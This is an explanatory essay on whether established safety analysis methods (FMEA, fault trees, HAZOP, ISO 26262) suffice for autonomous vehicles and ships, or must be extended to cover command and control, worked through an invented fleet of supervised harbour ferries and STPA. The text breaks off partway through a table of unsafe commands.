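# Can existing safety models be used unchanged for autonomous systems, or must they be extended to cover command and control?

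## Safety models, autonomous systems, and command and control

A safety model is a structured description of how a system could cause harm. Engineers build one before the system enters service and use it to find hazards, estimate risk and justify decisions. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the system's surroundings. For example, a ship drifting without power is in a hazardous state, but harm follows only if rocks or other vessels lie in its path. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. The decisions may be made by a designer, such as whether to fit a second engine, or by a regulator, such as whether to let the ship sail.

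Two of the best-known safety analysis methods date from the early 1960s. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A year later, while examining the design of a phenol plant, a team at the British chemical company ICI began the work that became the hazard and operability study. Machines of that era normally had a trained person in charge on site. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, uncrewed ships and many drones, choose and carry out actions without moment-to-moment human control, though people may supervise them.

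In March 2019, 47 specialists met in Trondheim, Norway, to discuss how to assess autonomous systems. The organisers had started with the safety of autonomous ships and wondered whether aviation and land transport faced the same difficulties. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, record that one group asked whether engineers could apply existing approaches unchanged. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved, and observe that much current practice mirrors the methods engineers use for ordinary computer-controlled machinery.

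### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that a part or system does what its designers specified for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. The two often go together, but Ramos and colleagues give an example of reliable software that is unsafe. An autonomous system strays outside the conditions it was designed for. The safe response is to stop, but the control software tries to recover and carry on. It executes that routine perfectly every time, yet the action can still cause an accident.

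Engineers can also make a system safer in ways that make it less reliable. They commonly design parts to "fail safe", so that a fault causes a shutdown rather than an uncontrolled action. A vehicle that shuts down at every doubtful sensor reading will abandon many journeys. The loss of reliability matters more without a crew, because there may be nobody on hand to make a repair during the journey.

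### An example: ten harbour ferries

In an invented example, ten small uncrewed ferries carry passengers across a harbour. Each one steers itself, keeps clear of other traffic and docks. Two people in a shore control centre watch all ten, and either can send a ferry an instruction or take over its steering. Commands and status reports travel over a radio link, with a satellite link as backup. The example is plausible, since the Norwegian University of Science and Technology was already testing a half-scale autonomous passenger ferry at the time of the Trondheim meeting.

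The two people ashore are remote supervisors, meaning people who watch, advise or take over one or more autonomous systems from elsewhere. The ferries also have an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they are designed to operate in, such as this harbour in winds below a certain strength and with a certain visibility. When a ferry cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition. This might mean holding position clear of the shipping channel, which is harder than stopping a car at the roadside because a boat drifts with its engines off.

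### The established methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Engineers list the parts of the system, how each part can fail, and what each failure would cause. For a ferry, the parts would include the radar, the steering motor and the radio receiver, and one line might record that a jammed steering motor leaves the ferry turning in circles. The resulting table shows which failures matter most and which the design already tolerates.

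A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, as PTC's *FTA Overview* explains. The analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as "ferry out of contact with the shore", and traces it back to combinations of causes joined by AND and OR gates. Here the top gate is an AND, because the radio link and the satellite link must both be down. If the analyst has probabilities for the causes, the tree also gives the probability of the event. Suppose that each link is down one per cent of the time and that the two fail independently. Both are then down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about one hour in 10,000. If the ferry needed both links at once, the gate would be an OR, and the probabilities would roughly add, to two per cent.

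In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of designers, operators and specialists holds a series of meetings to find dangerous deviations from what the designers intended. The team divides the system into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function. For the function "send a stop command", the team considers a command that never arrives, one that arrives late, and one that goes to the wrong ferry. It notes the likely causes and consequences of each deviation, then decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. Teams first applied the method to fluids in pipes, where "no flow" and "reverse flow" have obvious meanings, but now also apply it to software and procedures.

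A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The results of hazard analyses such as FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP can all serve as evidence in it. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, call safety cases the foundational means of demonstrating safety in the nuclear, defence and aerospace sectors. Because the setting is part of the claim, a sound safety case for the ten ferries in a sheltered harbour would not cover the same ferries on an open coast.

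Analysts using a newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it.

### Autonomy and its levels

Organisations do not agree on what "autonomous" means. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a panel advising the US Department of Defense used the word to mean the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. Under a much stricter technical standard that Barker and colleagues cite, an autonomous system can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention or oversight. The ten ferries meet only the first definition, since none of them ever selects a different harbour to serve.

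Many industries grade autonomy on a scale. The usual one for road vehicles is SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a person drives with support from the machine. The important step for safety is between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone standing by to take over.

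Shipping has several scales at once. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses four degrees, which gCaptain, a trade news site, spells out:

| IMO degree | Who is aboard | Who or what controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers | Seafarers, with automated decision support |
| Two | Seafarers, available if needed | People at a remote location |
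| Three | Nobody | People at a remote location |
| Four | Nobody | The ship's own systems |

Barker and colleagues also list scales from the British defence regulator and from Lloyd's Register and DNV, two societies that set technical standards for ships and certify them.

A single number on any of these scales can leave out what people still do. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012) reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them unhelpful to designers. It found that the scales drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator or supervisor, and wrongly implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. For example, one of the ferries may cross open water on its own and then, in a strong crosswind, have a supervisor steer it into the dock, moving from Degree Four to Degree Three within ten minutes. Neither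 degree records how many vessels each supervisor is watching, so a fleet with two supervisors would carry the same label as a fleet with ten.

A car's level of driving automation can also depend on what a person outside the car does. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. To get past, it must cross the centre line into oncoming traffic, so it calls the fleet's operations centre. The car counts as Level 3 if a person there steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, but as Level 4 if the person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) traces how later versions of the standard came to recognise human roles, fleet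 operations and remote assistance centres.

The newest maritime rules contain the same tension. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code). It took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships, so it does not cover passenger ferries like the ten in the example. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes a ship as autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention, yet the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from ashore. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew, aboard or remote, should be able to supervise the system and override it. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which is based on an advanced draft, Friedman doubts that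 any function could be completely autonomous under a code that also requires human oversight. A list of who may intervene, and by what means, is more useful to a safety assessor than the label "autonomous".

### Two meanings of "command and control"

In its wide sense, command and control is the arrangement of authority, communication links, feedback and handover through which people and machines direct an autonomous system. Handover is the moment when control passes between a machine and a person or between two people. Engineers can draw the arrangement as a control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and machines. Kasimatis explains in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that the MASS Code takes this wide view, in which safety depends on the ship, the remote operations centre, the digital link between them and the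 people at both ends.

Aviation specialists often use the abbreviation C2 to mean just the C2 link, the data link that carries commands to an uncrewed vehicle and its status back. This link is only one part of command and control. If the radio link to ferry six works perfectly but each of the two supervisors believes the other has taken charge of the ferry, command and control has failed. Even thorough testing of the link would not reveal this problem.

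### Redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not remove it. The satellite link backs up the radio. The second supervisor may back up the first, but only if both can notice the same problem. Fault trees expose single points of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, so they help engineers decide where to spend money on redundancy. Ramos and colleagues expect that autonomous systems may need more redundancy than the crewed versions they replace. Redundancy helps less when a common-cause failure, such as a power cut at the shore centre, disables several supposedly separate channels at once.

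### Three answers to the question

One answer is to use the existing models unchanged. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos and Vesely (2002) wrote with colleagues for NASA, already allows human and software errors as events in a tree alongside hardware failures. On this view, a supervisor's slip or a software fault fits into a familiar kind of analysis. The accidents may not be new either. Ships will still collide and catch fire, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of the issues they raise also apply to conventional systems, although they do not conclude that current practice is enough.

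The Trondheim group preferred to keep the existing models and supplement them with assessments of "the command and control structures". It judged that the models would work for only part of the assessment, because analysts would struggle to obtain frequencies for some events. But the group saw no reason to dismiss methods that had served well and were fairly efficient. Barker and colleagues similarly argue for extending IEC 61508, a widely used international standard for safety-related electronic equipment, to cover artificial intelligence.

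Others would rebuild safety models around different ideas. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) calls for a "paradigm change" from preventing component failures to enforcing safe behaviour in the system as a whole. She and Thomas argue that analysts cannot find some causes of accidents by studying a system's parts separately, and that the analysis needs a different theoretical foundation. The Trondheim participants also discussed resilience engineering, which starts from how well a system absorbs and recovers from disruptions, without first predicting how often they will occur.

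Existing safety models may be enough for some parts of a vessel but not for others. IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sorts artificial intelligence into three classes. Barker and colleagues apply these classes to ships, and a single harbour ferry could carry all three. Class 1 is typically rule-based software with fixed behaviour, and existing standards are sufficient for it. Class 2 needs additional methods, and would include a camera system that was trained to recognise boats before going to sea and is cross-checked by radar. Class 3 includes controllers that keep changing their own behaviour while under way, and there is not yet an accepted way to reduce their risk far enough.

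## What established methods assume and which assumptions fail

Most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the assumptions behind them about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Five assumptions matter most for autonomous systems: designers can fully specify the intended behaviour, accidents start with a failed part, a human who is present will catch errors, designers know the operating environment, and the system does not change after approval. None of these was ever quite true of older machines, but a driver or crew often compensated.

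### Complete specifications

HAZOP and FMEA both need a clear statement of what the designers intended, because without one nobody can say what counts as a deviation or a failure. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines malfunctioning behaviour by comparison with the "design intent". Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this implies a system is safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. They give the example of a system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which broke the law and led to a safety recall. A HAZOP team that accepted that specification would have listed a full stop as the deviation.

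Designers of autonomous systems often cannot write a complete specification. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, observe that a person told to drive from York to London will fill in the details on the way. When a machine drives, its designers must transfer those decisions to it, although they can define the objectives only partly or implicitly. Some functions that use machine learning have no explicit specification, because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing rules. A HAZOP team can consider what happens if a ferry's camera system detects "no" boat, but no document specifies exactly which images contain a boat.

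In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) compares several machines to show how writing a complete controller in advance becomes harder. A thermostat has such a controller, which turns the heating on at the minimum temperature and off at the maximum. An automatic train shuttle usually has a similar controller for its safety functions and works out other commands during the journey. Designers cannot write a complete controller in advance for a robot car, because other vehicles come and go unpredictably and traffic rules are hard to formalise. The car has to plan a short way ahead from its current picture of the road.

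A single vehicle can contain some functions that suit standard HAZOP and others that call for a modified version. HAZOP works as before on the stop command and the speed limit near the dock, because their intended behaviour can be specified briefly. McDermid and colleagues also keep conventional processes for the parts of an autonomous system that do not use machine learning. For perception, they propose a modified HAZOP that covers sensor limits and the typical errors of learned software.

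### Failed parts

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes FMEA and fault trees as methods that model an accident as a chain of events, most of them component failures or human errors. The usual remedies are to make the components more reliable or to add an AND gate, so that something else must also go wrong before an accident can happen. She accepts that this approach works well for physical failures in relatively simple systems.

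Leveson writes that the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander were lost even though their components met their specified requirements and behaved as their designers had planned. The designers had overlooked or misunderstood how that behaviour would affect the system as a whole. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could have listed every possible component failure on either craft and still missed the cause. Neither craft had a crew, so both cases bear directly on autonomous systems.

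Such accidents matter more now mainly because of software. As Leveson notes in her 2026 paper, software does not wear out or stop at random. It usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. One of her examples is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, where features that developers had deliberately included in the process control software made the reaction harder for the operators to control.

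The chain can include a person as one more part that fails, but this often explains little. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight management system to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The system selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the entry, including a rushed crew, a chart that labelled Rozo "R", a display that gave no warning and gaps in the airline's training. All seven fit the sequence of events. A fault tree box marked "pilot selects wrong beacon" would be accurate, but it would not show the airline or the manufacturer what to change.

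Parts still fail, so McDermid and colleagues retain classical FMEA and the search for single points of failure. They also include the errors of learned software, such as overlooking or misclassifying an object. But even for hardware, engineers may lack the information to complete an FMEA. According to *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019), existing fault models are largely unsuited to the defects of the advanced chips these systems need.

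### A person on the spot

Under ISO 26262, the driver's ability to prevent an accident is part of the risk rating. Analysts rate each hazardous event on severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to react correctly and in time to avoid the harm). A table in the standard combines the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Higher levels require a more rigorous development process, while a rating of "QM", below A, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

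Suppose that a fault makes a car drift out of its lane on a motorway. The analysts put severity and exposure in their highest classes, so the rating depends on controllability:

| Who could correct the drift | Controllability class | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of drivers | C1 | ASIL B |
| Between 90% and 99% of drivers | C2 | ASIL C |
| Fewer than 90% of drivers | C3 | ASIL D |
| Nobody, because there is no driver | C3 by default | ASIL D |

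If controllability class C3 applies to every hazard, the rating depends on severity and exposure alone. A fault that rates ASIL B with a driver then rates ASIL D without one. The rating no longer separates faults that a driver could easily have corrected from faults that nobody could. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles.

Engineers build steering more carefully when it has a higher rating, but a driverless car still has nobody to take over if the steering fails. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) identifies three implicit assumptions in the car industry's approach: the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, the driver is always aware of the surroundings because they are always driving, and a faulty function can usually switch itself off. For example, if the air suspension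 fails, the system shuts down and a dashboard light warns the driver, who then drives more cautiously. A driverless car has no driver to respond to the warning.

She also notices a contradiction. One reason to automate cars is that drivers make mistakes, yet the safety analysis assumes that more than 90% of drivers will keep control after a fault, except in situations rated as difficult or uncontrollable.

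Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, revised the model of driving that underlies these ratings. They divided the older model's single box for the driver's control of the car into three levels: strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as following another vehicle; and control, such as steering and braking. They also added what the person or machine in control believes about the surroundings, and a check of that belief against new information from the senses or sensors. For each driving task, they recorded who does it, who monitors it, and who could recognise a developing danger and act.

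Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on three driver assistance features. Adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, adjusts the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver shares the monitoring. If another car cuts in and brakes, the system may need more braking force than it has authority to apply. A driver would probably have seen the car coming across and reacted sooner. Traffic jam assist, a Level 3 feature, affected 8 of the 26 groups of driving tasks. For the basic control tasks among them, the system did the driving and monitoring but shared responsibility for safety with the driver. They cite research in which drivers who were out of the control loop responded more slowly and sometimes steered too sharply. A fault that belongs in class C1 with an attentive driver might therefore belong in C2 or C3 when the driver is in the car but out of the control loop.

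The revised model does not produce a rating, and its three trials stopped at Level 3. But the same questions are useful for a driverless vehicle, where each of the driver's tasks must pass to the machine, a remote supervisor or nobody. A remote supervisor should count towards controllability only if they can notice the problem, reach the vehicle over a working link and act in time. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres per second and could leave its lane before a remote supervisor had understood the situation, so a C3 rating would be right. A ferry moving at 3 metres per second takes 100 seconds to reach a stationary boat 300 metres away. If ferry engineers used the same scheme, they could give the supervisor some credit, but less if that person were watching several other ferries.

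Monkhouse argues that controllability stays relevant up to Level 4 but not at Level 5. This is hard to apply to a Level 4 taxi with an empty driver's seat, where only a remote supervisor or other road users could provide the control. Her proposal for rewording hazards is more convincing. Engineers may define unintended acceleration relative to the driver's request, for example as exceeding it by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. Without a driver, there is no such request, so she prefers hazards that someone outside the car could observe, such as failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. With that change, engineers can keep much of the existing hazard analysis, including the judgements of severity and exposure.

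### A known environment

A safety case applies to a stated setting, and the hazard studies behind it usually assume that setting holds. On older machines, an operator kept the system within its limits. A pilot, for instance, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous system must by default enforce the limits itself. It must not start a journey in unsuitable conditions, and it must respond safely if conditions change without warning.

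Some autonomous systems operate in a known environment. McDermid and colleagues give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. They say that railways of this kind have good safety records. The established methods suit such a system because its engineers control most of what it will encounter.

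Public roads are much less predictable. Koopman and Widen are concerned that hazards there may have a "heavy-tailed" distribution, with a very large number of different hazards that each occur very rarely. Developers could deal with every hazard they had seen in testing and still leave a substantial risk. Learned software may also fail to detect when it has reached its limits. If the training images included too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Developers who follow ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a fault, search for unknown dangerous scenarios, but Koopman and Widen object that the standard still assumes they will have found enough of them before release.

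McDermid and colleagues therefore recommend identifying hazards scenario by scenario and planning separately for operation outside the intended conditions. For example, a ferry may meet unexpected fog halfway across a harbour. The existing analysis of a clear-weather crossing remains valid, but engineers must also establish how the ferry will detect the fog, where it can safely wait, and who decides when it may continue.

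### No change after approval

The car industry presumes that a vehicle is safe when it goes into series production. It treats any safety defect found later as a mistake in development or manufacturing, which the maker may have to correct through a recall. This makes sense for a brake pedal, which does the same job for the life of the car.

But a system can become dangerous through many small changes. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, managers had stopped the refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. Leveson argues that no single decision made the plant unsafe, but that together they left it in a state where any slight error could cause a major accident. A similar leak the year before did not have the same catastrophic consequences. A safety study based on the plant's intended design would have missed these changes.

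Autonomous systems can change faster than a chemical plant. A developer can send new software to a whole fleet overnight, and the controllers that Barker and colleagues put in Class 3 keep changing their own behaviour while operating. The surroundings can change too. If the harbour operator buys five more ferries but hires no more supervisors, the original ten remain as the regulator approved them, but each supervisor has more ferries to watch.

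Engineers can still use the original analysis as a list of things to check. Leveson proposes recording the assumptions behind a design during the hazard analysis and then monitoring whether they still hold. For the ferries, one assumption might be that nobody supervises more than five at a time. She contrasts this with the process industry's habit of counting leaks, which would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades. Koopman and Widen's proposed definition would require safety engineering to include feedback from vehicles in service. McDermid and colleagues write that the issues their own approach has yet to address include keeping an autonomous system safe throughout its life.

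### A fault tree for a ferry that fails to avoid a boat

One of the harbour ferries is on course to hit a small boat. A simple fault tree for the collision would look like this:

- The ferry hits the boat if either of these things happens (OR gate):
  - The ferry loses all power and can neither turn nor stop.
  - Nobody orders an avoiding manoeuvre in time, which requires both of these conditions (AND gate):
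    - The ferry's own system gives no order, because its computer crashes or because its radar and camera both fail.
    - No order arrives from the shore, because the supervisor does not notice the danger or because the radio and satellite links are both down.

The tree is useful. It shows that a loss of power is enough to cause the collision by itself, which gives the designers a good reason to fit a backup supply. However, it leaves out several other ways in which the ferry could hit the boat:

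| Cause | In the tree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | Yes | A part has failed |
| Radar and camera both fail | Yes | Parts have failed |
| Both links are down | Yes | Parts have failed |
| Supervisor does not notice the danger | Yes | The tree treats it as a human error, but does not explain it |
| Camera software mistakes a kayak for driftwood | No | The camera and computer are both working |
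| Docking software and avoidance software order opposite turns | No | Each program meets its own specification |
| Ferry and boat keep turning the same way to avoid each other | No | The danger comes from their reactions to each other |
| Each supervisor thinks the other has taken over | No | Both people have noticed the danger and both links work |
| A new rowing club brings many more small boats | No | The tree describes the harbour as it was at approval |

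An analyst can add a box to a fault tree for any of these causes, and a more experienced analyst would probably include some of them from the start. But the analyst has to think of the cause first, and a tree offers little help with that. Repeated reactions between two vessels are also awkward to draw as a chain of events, because each vessel's movement is both a cause and an effect of the other's.

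Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, studied a similar problem in the air, where a drone must stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from other aircraft. They did not think fault trees were enough, partly because such methods require a probability for each failure. Instead, they applied HAZOP guide words, including "no", "late" and "conflicting", to the command for an avoidance manoeuvre. They then used a step from STPA to search the drone's control loop, from sensors to controller to actuators, for flaws that could cause each deviation. They also extended the loop to include the other aircraft, whose movements help determine whether the drone's manoeuvre succeeds.

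The same procedure would help with the ferry. The guide word "conflicting" would prompt a team to consider the docking and avoidance programs together, and the extended control loop would include the boat's reactions. The procedure would be less useful for revealing the confusion between the two supervisors, unless the team also added the people ashore and the commands each may give to the diagram. HAZOP, one of the oldest methods, can therefore find some of the missing causes if the team applies it to commands as well as equipment and borrows the control loop from STPA.

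### Supplement, rebuild or redefine

McDermid and colleagues hold that autonomy does not undermine established safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them. Their best argument is that the old problems remain. An uncrewed vessel can still lose its engine or communications, and this may be harder to deal with when nobody is aboard. An engineer who abandoned FMEA would have to find another way to look for the same failures. They have also shown that their additions are usable. For example, a team that had no part in writing their guidance on machine learning applied it to an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, though this does not show how many hazards the guidance would miss. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined precisely how much evidence a safety case needs, and that the long-established model in which faults lead to errors and then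 to failures needs reconsidering.

That last concession brings them close to Leveson, who thinks the underlying model of accidents is the main problem. She treats safety as a matter of control, and accidents as failures by people and machines to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. She says attempts to extend the traditional techniques to software have not succeeded in practice. The techniques also need a fairly detailed design, so results tend to arrive after changing the requirements has become very expensive. By then, she argues, there is strong pressure to show that the finished design is acceptable.

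Leveson's argument has limits, even for engineers who draw on her work. Downes and Chung model their analysis on STPA but keep HAZOP within it, and they expect the combination to be usable from the concept stage, before a detailed design exists. Control diagrams can also become unwieldy. Monkhouse and colleagues, who plan to consider STPA for use with their own model, cite one with 26 elements for an automated lane-centring system. Several of Leveson's main cases, including Bhopal, involved heavily staffed plants, so autonomy did not create the weaknesses they reveal in the old methods.

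The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "paradigm change" suggests. In 2026 Leveson wrote that her approach extends the old assumptions rather than discarding them, and that engineers must still control component failures. McDermid and colleagues would start from the existing process and add to it, whereas Leveson would start from control and treat a failed part as one of several ways to lose control. For the ferries, either approach should lead engineers to examine both the steering motor and the supervisors' instructions, though Leveson's makes it harder to leave the supervisors until last.

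Koopman and Widen accept that existing hazard analysis techniques still apply, but they want to change what engineers mean by "safety". ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as injury to people. Koopman and Widen would instead require a system to satisfy a set of safety constraints. One of these would usually be a limit on risk, and others might concern the law or the unfair distribution of harm. In their example, a technology halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. A calculation of total risk would favour it, but many people would not accept it.

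Koopman and Widen were also thinking of robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped when they were unsure what to do and got in the way of emergency crews. A ferry could similarly stop in the path of a lifeboat. Even if the ferry hit nothing and worked exactly as its designers intended, someone could die because the lifeboat arrived late. Koopman and Widen admit that a vehicle designer cannot analyse every effect on the outside world, and suggest simple rules of behaviour instead, such as moving out of the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby.

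One objection is that engineers could simply interpret the existing definitions more broadly. Koopman and Widen reply that a company whose main aim is to comply with a standard has an incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, so the intended meaning should be written into the standard. Engineers can also address the wider concerns without calling all of them safety. McDermid and colleagues, for example, assess whether a system is socially and ethically acceptable in a separate process, which then influences the safety requirements.

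The case for new wording is strongest for operating limits. Koopman and Widen deliberately remove the phrase about a "given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that developers must also show what happens when the system leaves that environment. They would still allow a safety case to assign a human operator to enforce the limits. The ferry company could make a shore supervisor responsible for stopping the service in high winds, but it would have to show that the supervisor has a reliable wind reading, the authority to stop all ten ferries and a link that still works in a storm.

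## How to model who commands the system

A safety case can rely on a shore supervisor only if the analysis behind it covers what the supervisor does. Every analysis needs a boundary between the system and its surroundings. When Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) derived safety requirements for autonomous systems in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, it was not obvious to them which side the people belonged on. If the ferry analysts leave the supervisors outside, the supervisors count as surroundings, like the weather, and nobody examines whether they can do the job. If the supervisors are inside, the analysts have to study their screens, training and workload as well as the radar and the motors.

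### Seven human roles

Alexander and colleagues list seven roles that people play around an autonomous system. They warn that an analyst who ignores any of these roles will miss part of the risk.

| Role | Example on the ferries |
|---|---|
| Safety function | A supervisor stops a ferry that has not noticed a swimmer |
| Doing what the machine cannot | A supervisor docks a ferry in a strong crosswind |
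| General intelligence | A supervisor decides what to do about a drifting barge that no procedure covers |
| Mediator and liaison | A supervisor tells the harbour master what ferry six is about to do |
| Maintainer | A technician cleans the camera lenses |
| Peer | A kayaker crosses a ferry's path |
| Rescuer | A boat crew tows in a ferry that has lost power |

Some of these people are easy to forget. Alexander and colleagues mention a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone. The kayaker also matters, because she has to predict what the ferry will do. An autonomous system can be "too clever and flexible to be safe", so designers may have to rule out manoeuvres that would be safe on their own, much as British drivers keep to the left even on an empty road.

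Alexander and colleagues warn against relying on a standby operator to prevent every hazard. Operators in nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods, and then have to step in suddenly without recent practice. Pilots and air traffic controllers avoid much of this problem because their work keeps them involved. Supervising ten ferries that mostly run autonomously would be more like working in a plant control room. Alexander and colleagues therefore advise analysts to start with no operator whose only role is safety, and to add one only when the analysis shows a need.

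Alexander and colleagues also suspect that many people count the same safety margin more than once. With no crew aboard to be hurt, designers could accept less reliable parts or less operator control and still meet the same limit on deaths. But any margin they use to justify less reliable parts is no longer available to justify less operator control. The ferry company has little of this margin because its boats carry passengers.

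### One operator or a whole system

Alexander and colleagues propose the Combined Autonomous System as an "adequate" solution. It consists of the machine, its external controls and one responsible operator, and analysts study how this combination responds in the scenarios they expect. From the outside, it is indistinguishable from a crewed vehicle, so the top-level requirements can stay the same. For example, a ferry has to give way to a yacht whether a person or a computer is steering. Naming one responsible person also suits existing laws and institutions, which often assume that somebody is in charge.

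The weakness is that this leads towards "one operator, one site of blame". If a supervisor misses an alert, investigators might not ask who gave her so many ferries to watch or who designed the alert. The idea also fits a fleet badly. Ten Combined Autonomous Systems would have to share two supervisors, and an analysis of ferry six alone would not show that both supervisors were busy with ferry three.

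Alexander and colleagues prefer a model of the whole system, in which both people and machines have responsibilities, abilities and limits. Analysts can then ask smaller questions, such as who can send a particular command and what that person can see, instead of asking where the human belongs. In 2009 Alexander and colleagues could not name a textbook that taught beginners this kind of modelling. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook fills much of that gap.

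### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and explain how they could come about.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the ferries, losses would include deaths, damaged boats and stranded passengers. Hazards must be states of the whole system, not of one part. "Radar failure" does not qualify because it is only one possible cause, and naming it at this stage would draw attention away from others. "Ferry under way" does not qualify either, since a ferry has to move to do its job. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The ferry team might start with three:

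- A ferry comes too close to another vessel, a person in the water or a fixed object.
- A ferry moves while passengers are boarding or leaving.
- A ferry blocks the shipping channel or the path of an emergency vessel.

The team turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, a ferry must keep a safe distance from other vessels. The team also states what must happen if a ferry breaks the constraint, but does not yet choose the equipment.

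Next, the team draws the control structure. Commands run downwards, feedback runs upwards, and a higher position means more authority. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, has a way of choosing commands and a picture of the current situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The ferry diagram would contain these elements:

| Controller | Commands | Controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
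| Ferry company | Staffing, weather limits, procedures | Both supervisors | Incident reports, workload records |
| Supervisor A | Hold position, resume, take over steering, return steering | Navigation computers on all ten ferries | Position, camera pictures, alerts |
| Supervisor B | The same as Supervisor A | Navigation computers on all ten ferries | The same as Supervisor A |
| Navigation computer | Steering angle, motor power | Steering and motors on its own ferry | Speed, heading, radar, camera |

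The team uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback that controller needs. If a supervisor must take over when a camera becomes unreliable, the ferry has to report the camera's condition. The team can leave the radio and satellite equipment until the last step, because at first it matters only that the supervisor will have some way to send the command. An arrow in the diagram does not guarantee that the command will arrive or that anyone will obey it.

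In this diagram, both supervisors can command every ferry, but nothing connects them. Leveson and Thomas see an advantage in such parallel controllers, since either can abort an operation without asking permission. The problem is that each may assume the other will act. The company could instead place Supervisor A above Supervisor B, which would make their responsibilities clearer but slow A's orders. It could also let A bypass B in an emergency, or assign each ferry to one named supervisor at a time.

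### Four kinds of unsafe command

In the third step, the team examines each command in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Kind | Example on the ferries |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command creates a hazard | A supervisor does not order a ferry to hold position when there is an unrecognised kayak ahead |
| Giving the command creates a hazard | A supervisor orders a ferry to hold position in the shipping channel while a cargo ship is approaching |
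| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A supervisor takes over steering when the ferry is already too close to turn away |
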